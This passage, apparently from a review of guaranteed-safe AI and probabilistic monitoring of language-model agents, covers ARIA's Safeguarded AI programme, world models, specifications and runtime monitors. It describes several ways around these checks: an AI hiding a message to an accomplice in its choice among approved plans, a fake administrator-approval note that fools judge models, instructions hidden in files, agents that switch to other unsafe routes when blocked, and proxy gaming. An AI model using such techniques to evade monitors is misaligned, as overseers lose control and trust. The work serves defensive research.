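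Another way is to weight several world models by how well they fit the data. Exact calculations are usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate them. This avoids planning for the worst case everywhere, but a guarantee based on these weights can overstate safety if the true model is missing or has too little weight.

A third suggestion puts a number on the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least:

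(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. With ε = 0.00001, the bound for a day is only 0.42. Raising it to 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.00000012. To establish such a small ε by observation at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 26 million steps without a model error, which would take about 300 days. The observed steps would also have to resemble the ones the AI will take. A capable AI that searches for high-scoring plans may choose ones that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

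### Whether anyone can build the world model

A proof is about symbols and cannot ensure that they match the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AI was feasible. He argued that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within them. Even if they are right, knowing the basic laws doesn't provide a usable model. For example, nobody can calculate how a crowd will react to a robot from the behaviour of the atoms in the crowd. They acknowledge that deriving world models from physics would take an immense amount of computation.

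The gap is large in biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell engineered to have fewer genes. A human body has tens of trillions of much more complex cells, and the effects of a new virus may take years to appear. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with a perfect model, it would be hard to measure the body's initial state in enough detail.

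Supporters of the proposal answer that a useful guarantee doesn't require predicting everything a virus does. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. The check would err on the side of safety, rejecting some harmless or useful sequences, including some gene therapies. Sound abstractions rely on the same idea, but nobody has yet shown that such a biological model includes every route to harm.

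Another reply is that engineers can design a system that is easy to verify, instead of trying to verify whatever system they have. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then cover the software and hardware that compare a request with the list, while biologists would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens and an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The reply about design supports only the first guarantee, because the second depends on assessing how harmful a sequence could be.

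More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three components move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each threat would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a threat model does that too. A proof adds a calculation of what the assumptions imply together. This calculation is useful for the delivery robot because few people would see from the table that a route with a 2% risk on each pass has a total risk of 3.8%. It is less useful if the main doubt is whether the 2% is correct.

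They also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI's world model might be in a form that people can't read, and the proposal needs one that people can audit.

### Writing down "harm"

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to define than a hazard on a floor plan, which engineers can define by marking the cells the robot must not enter. Whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

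A measurable substitute may fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, a care robot told to minimise reported injuries could make injuries harder to report, even if reports had previously tracked real injuries closely. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because even unlimited data may fit several different sets of preferences.

Some requirements are easier to state for the whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can require a car to avoid collisions without defining which images show a pedestrian. They can also use a stricter condition than necessary, such as requiring the car to stay in a region from which the backup controller can always stop it safely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal account of the desired behaviour. But an error in that account undermines this proposal more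 directly than it undermines approaches that don't promise a guarantee.

A gatekeeper also leaves the AI free to choose among the plans that pass. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the choice can carry 10 bits of information. The AI could use it to pass a short message to an accomplice or to favour an aim that isn't in the specification. One remedy is to require a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, though an engineer can narrow the choice with extra rules.

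### Cost, competition and narrow domains

A company may skip an expensive safety measure if its competitors do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to become cheaper over time because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas each new model needs new tests. Reuse works best where the setting stays the same. A world model of an electricity grid would help developers verify the next grid controller, but not a medical robot.

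In the original ARIA thesis, Dalrymple used a simple game to study when rival developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple argued that cooperating could be rational if this approach made the world safe enough for unrestricted AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value. These thresholds depend on the game's assumptions, and the programme could at best provide evidence that developers would meet them.

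Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to the role of a tool also seems unstable to Hatfield-Dodds, because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action to take, carries out that action automatically and repeats. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that runs only programs that come with proofs, but this works only if all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware adopt it, and one country or company selling unrestricted chips could defeat it.

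Supporters increasingly say the approach suits well-understood domains, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and concede that it suits chatbots poorly. This narrower scope makes the proposal more credible but weakens the argument for its importance, because much of the case for guarantees concerns general AI systems that could manipulate people or act in unforeseen ways. These systems are the hardest to model, and verifying a grid controller doesn't make a chatbot on the same network safe.

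Narrow guarantees could still limit the damage that such a system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. These protections may not be enough if a dangerous AI can bypass the protected systems, for example by deceiving a power station's staff instead of breaking into its computers.

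### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA began funding work on these ideas in 2024. It originally planned to build tools for modelling and proof, develop AI systems that could use them, and demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA had set aside £18m for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work.

ARIA stopped that part shortly before the deadline for applications. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities without a dedicated project.

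Ammann, by then the programme's director, confirmed in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18m had moved from fine-tuning models to the tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The theory behind the programme still overlaps with the methods in the earlier sections. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. It also lists a project on stochastic modelling, verification and synthesis led by Radu Calinescu, whose group developed DeepDECS.

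Cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulties that critics raised. People designed the software, so its code provides much of the model, and some requirements are easy to write. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The work needed for such proofs had grown too quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce it.

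Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. According to its web page in December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. The programme thus combines proofs with the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers and the adversarial testing that Dalrymple found insufficient on its own.

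Such attacks are useful because a model of software can be incomplete too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires that nobody gain access without valid credentials, a thief who logs in with a password he tricked an employee into revealing doesn't violate it.

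### What AI-written proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a program that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath test, but people could still only hope to automate the verification of large programs. By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems, including solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is now much more realistic to expect an AI to supply a proof along with its code or plan, at least where people can state precisely what it has to prove.

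A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises. An AI can prove that "always long" meets the requirement of 0.95 if the side corridor's risk is 0.02, and that it fails if the risk is 0.06. Both proofs are correct, and a better prover wouldn't help the engineers find out which risk is correct for the building. They have to send the robot down the corridor repeatedly and count how often it fails. AI can help by suggesting measurements or noticing that the model leaves out a fire door, but the engineers also have to check these suggestions against the building.

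Making proofs easier to produce doesn't validate specifications either. ARIA's interview points out that a proof is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. A program that has memorised the expected outputs may pass the tests, but it won't have a valid proof. But an AI can still prove that a bad program meets an incomplete specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A programmer will probably notice this gap, but the specification for an electricity grid or a hospital may run to many pages and omit a requirement about an event that nobody has thought of.

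Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people audit them, for example by searching for surprising cases that a specification allows. Users will also need evidence that a proof applies to the version of the system they are running. AI can draft specifications as quickly as proofs, which creates a new risk if the same untrusted system writes both. A small program can catch errors in the proof, but people still have to judge whether the specification expresses what they want.

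## Checking agents built on language models (from 2025)

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes the next action, such as a command or an email. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it may write different commands on different runs. The same command may also give different results, for example because a web page has changed. The user may reply in any way, and an attacker may have hidden instructions in a file that the agent opens.

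Only the model's own text has known probabilities, because the model computes one for every possible next token. If each state is the full text so far, text generation is exactly a Markov chain. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² texts of five tokens, and an agent may write thousands of tokens. For users, attackers and web pages, nobody can list the possible outcomes. Covering them would take something like the world model in proposals for guaranteed safe AI. Methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore check a small part of the agent's behaviour or describe the behaviour coarsely.

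### Cutting text generation down to a small chain

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, made the chain small enough for a model checker. Their tool, LLMChecker, starts from a given text and keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has kept k of them. It does the same for each resulting text, up to a length of L tokens. At every step, the leftover probability goes to a terminal state representing all discarded texts. Another program scores the remaining texts, for example by counting male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability that a PCTL requirement about the scores holds.

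One test used the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5 tokens. The chain for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and gave a probability of 0.0365 for text that leans male and 0.0030 for text that leans female. Building and checking the chain for the male-leaning case took more than 13 hours.

The cut can leave out most of the probability. If each step keeps at least 0.8, five steps keep at least 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The total may be lower if 15 tokens don't add up to 0.8 at some step. The true probability of text that leans male could therefore be from 0.0365 to about 0.7, or higher.

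Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. The true probability of an outcome is at least its probability in the cut chain, and at most that value plus the probability the cut removed. They applied the theorem to a small language model that reads a description of a machine part and writes the sequence of operations for making it. Operations that shape the part must come first and finishing operations last.

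When the model always chose the likeliest token, it got every test part right after training on only 15% of the data. But valid sequences in the cut chain had an average probability of only 0.907. This rose to 0.974 with 70% of the data, so the true average lies between 0.974 and 1. No sequence in that chain broke the ordering rule, so the average probability that the model breaks it is between 0 and 0.026. Spieker and colleagues stress that a result of zero doesn't prove there are no violations. Keeping tokens that were much less likely reduced the probability left out of the chain only from 2.5% to 1.9%, because the model spreads it over many very unlikely continuations.

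The result also depends on how the software samples tokens. With 30% of the data, the model wrote correctly ordered sequences with probability at least 0.9 for 97% of the test parts. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, sharply reduced this share. An engineer who changes the temperature therefore has to repeat the check.

The same method found a larger problem in a model that writes chemical formulas as text. For 110 of 200 starting texts, the cut chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the average probability was 0.248 for complete formulas and 0.084 for valid ones, so about two-thirds of the probability of complete formulas went to invalid ones.

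Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used such chains to study how language models refuse harmful requests. Four small open models refused all 100 requests when they always chose the likeliest token, so a test using only that answer would rate them the same. The chains kept at most two tokens per step for eight steps, and a language model judged which continuations were harmful. The average probability of a harmful continuation was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. If that probability is 0.211 for a given request, a user who tries ten times has a 0.91 probability of getting at least one harmful continuation. These figures cover only the first eight tokens of an answer and assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

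All these chains start from one fixed text and contain no tool results. If the office assistant opens a web page, the page becomes part of the text and changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Engineers would need a new chain for every page the assistant might open.

### Learning a chain from logged runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, models what the agent does rather than the text. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. The system counts the transitions between these states in logged runs. Of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 0.168. The system adds 1 to the count of every physically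 possible transition so that none gets a probability of 0 just because it is missing from the logs.

PRISM then computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. ProbGuard predicts what the agent will do, assuming it behaves as it did in the logs, whereas a probabilistic shield computes how safely the agent could act from now on.

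Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini:

| Response to predicted risk | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

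Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented almost all violations, but mostly by ending runs before the agent finished. Warnings kept the agent far more useful, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

They also tested the monitor on the driving software Apollo, which uses neural networks and hand-written rules instead of a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, including one at 0.01 seconds, and each risk calculation took about 0.1 seconds. At θ = 0.7 the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run.

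The statistical bound limits the difference between the predicted and the true probability of staying safe. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 logged runs. The driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 with a weaker form of the bound, which relies on the observed frequencies alone. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for estimating a single probability this precisely. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, for which Hoeffding's margin is 0.25. They show that the monitor can be useful, but they used too few runs to give its predictions the statistical guarantee.

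Even with enough runs, the bound would no longer apply if the language model changed. It compares the learned chain with the behaviour of the agent that produced the logs, and a new model may act differently in every state. A new task or a rewritten prompt causes the same problem. Engineers would have to collect new logs, or at least check the old predictions against new runs.

The coarse states can also mislead the monitor on the original task. Suppose the agent leaves the stove on equally often to answer the door and to carry in the shopping. It returns in time with probability 0.99 when it answers the door and 0.6 when it carries in the shopping. The states don't record why it left, so the chain predicts about 0.8 in both cases, and a monitor with θ = 0.7 never warns when the agent leaves to carry in the shopping. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover errors caused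 by states that omit something important.

### Bounding risk without assuming independence

A monitor can also check each proposed action based on the run so far, without predicting what the agent will do next. But its information is uncertain, because detectors of confidential text make mistakes and redaction tools miss things. Suppose a violation requires two such errors, each with probability 0.05. If they are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the same unusual phrase causes both, they always happen together and the risk is 0.05. When the relationship between the errors is unknown, the monitor can only guarantee that the risk is at most 0.05.

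Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute such bounds for whole runs. In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1:

| Event | If independent | Highest possible |
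|---|---|---|
| A is confidential and its redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| The combined file is confidential | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

If both events must happen, the highest possible probability is the smaller of their two probabilities. If either event is enough, the highest possible probability is the sum of the two, up to 1. A monitor that blocks at a risk of 0.3 would let the file through if it assumed independence. This assumption makes a larger difference if the agent redacts the file twice. If the failures were independent, the chance of both attempts failing would be only 0.01, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

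Applying these two rules step by step can give an unnecessarily high bound when the same fact affects a result in several ways. An exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of facts, which is about 10^12 variables for 40 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers. Every joint distribution of the facts gives a valid table of these numbers, so the highest risk over all valid tables is at least the true worst case. It may be higher because some valid tables don't match any joint distribution.

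They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, adding a final step that shares the result. For each limit on risk, the table gives the share of actions above that limit that each method blocked:

| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 60% | 70% | 64% |
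| Yes-or-no cut-off for each detector | 72% | 70% | 94% |

The bound from pairs also caused no unnecessary blocks on these tasks. It took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with about one second for Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds. On a second benchmark, ATBench, it again blocked every action above the limit, though it also blocked a few actions unnecessarily at the highest limit. On programs that test whether encryption software leaks secrets, it took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3.

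The comparison in the table exaggerates the effect of assuming independence, because the sampling method also drew each detector's probability at random from its permitted range. When it used the top of the range instead, it blocked 96%, 83% and 94% of the actions above the three limits. The detector probabilities were randomly generated, and the correct answer for each action came from an exact worst-case calculation. The tests therefore show that the method closely approximates the worst case, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

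Unlike ProbGuard's bound, this one can still hold after the language model is changed, because it requires no assumption about how the agent chooses actions. But it requires correct error rates for the detectors, and these rates may rise if the new model's files and messages are harder to classify. It also requires a rule for how each tool passes on confidential information, which is easy to write for a copy command but not for a script that the agent has just written.

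Long runs are also a problem. If an agent combines 20 files that are each confidential with probability 0.05, the highest possible risk is 1, whereas it would be 0.64 if the files were independent. The monitor would block the result under any limit unless engineers know how the errors are related. The bound falls if the files are likely to be confidential together, for example because they come from the same folder.

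### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which requirements a monitor can enforce if it must decide before each action whether to allow it and can't undo anything. The monitor must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proved that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and the monitor can tell from its records whether the next action would reach that point. "Never pay one recipient more than £1,000 a day" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" both meet these conditions.

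A monitor that can only allow or block actions can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent requests a payment, the monitor can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. A system that can hold the payment until the agent confirms it avoids this problem. Engineers can also require the confirmation to be the next action, which the monitor can enforce by blocking everything else until the agent confirms. In temporal logic terms, this kind of monitor can enforce "never enter the hazard" but not "eventually reach the goal," so it can keep an agent from doing harm but can't make it finish its task.

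Engineers also need to check the rules themselves, since a badly written rule may never block anything. Ray showed that no algorithm can detect this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, because such counters can simulate any computer program. The check is possible if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Payment caps and withdrawn permissions meet these conditions. But a rule that passes the check may still not express what its author meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

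### Detectors that fail and agents that react

Ray's result assumes that the monitor gets correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?". In practice, a language model often has to judge the answers. Engineers can use known violations to set the judge's threshold, with the same conformal reasoning that bounds a camera network's errors. To keep the total risk of missing a violation at 0.05 over a run of 20 actions, they can limit the risk to 0.0025 per action, which requires at least 399 example violations.

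With too few examples, the only threshold that meets the limit blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested with a limit of 0.05 for a single action. That limit requires at least 19 violations in the half of the data that sets the threshold, but the two halves together contained only 35. With a limit of 0.1, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

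The guarantee also requires new violations to resemble the examples, which an attacker can prevent. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect their detectors' error rates in this way, so such a note could invalidate their bound too.

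Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a monitor, but when a monitor blocks their first attempt at a violation, one gives up and the other tries a different violation. No log from unmonitored runs can distinguish them. ProbGuard learns from such logs, so its predictions may become inaccurate after its first warning.

Ray measured this effect by running an agent with and without monitors on 949 tasks that included attacks. A strict monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of actions and left 30 successful attacks. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the lenient monitor prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running.

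Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.
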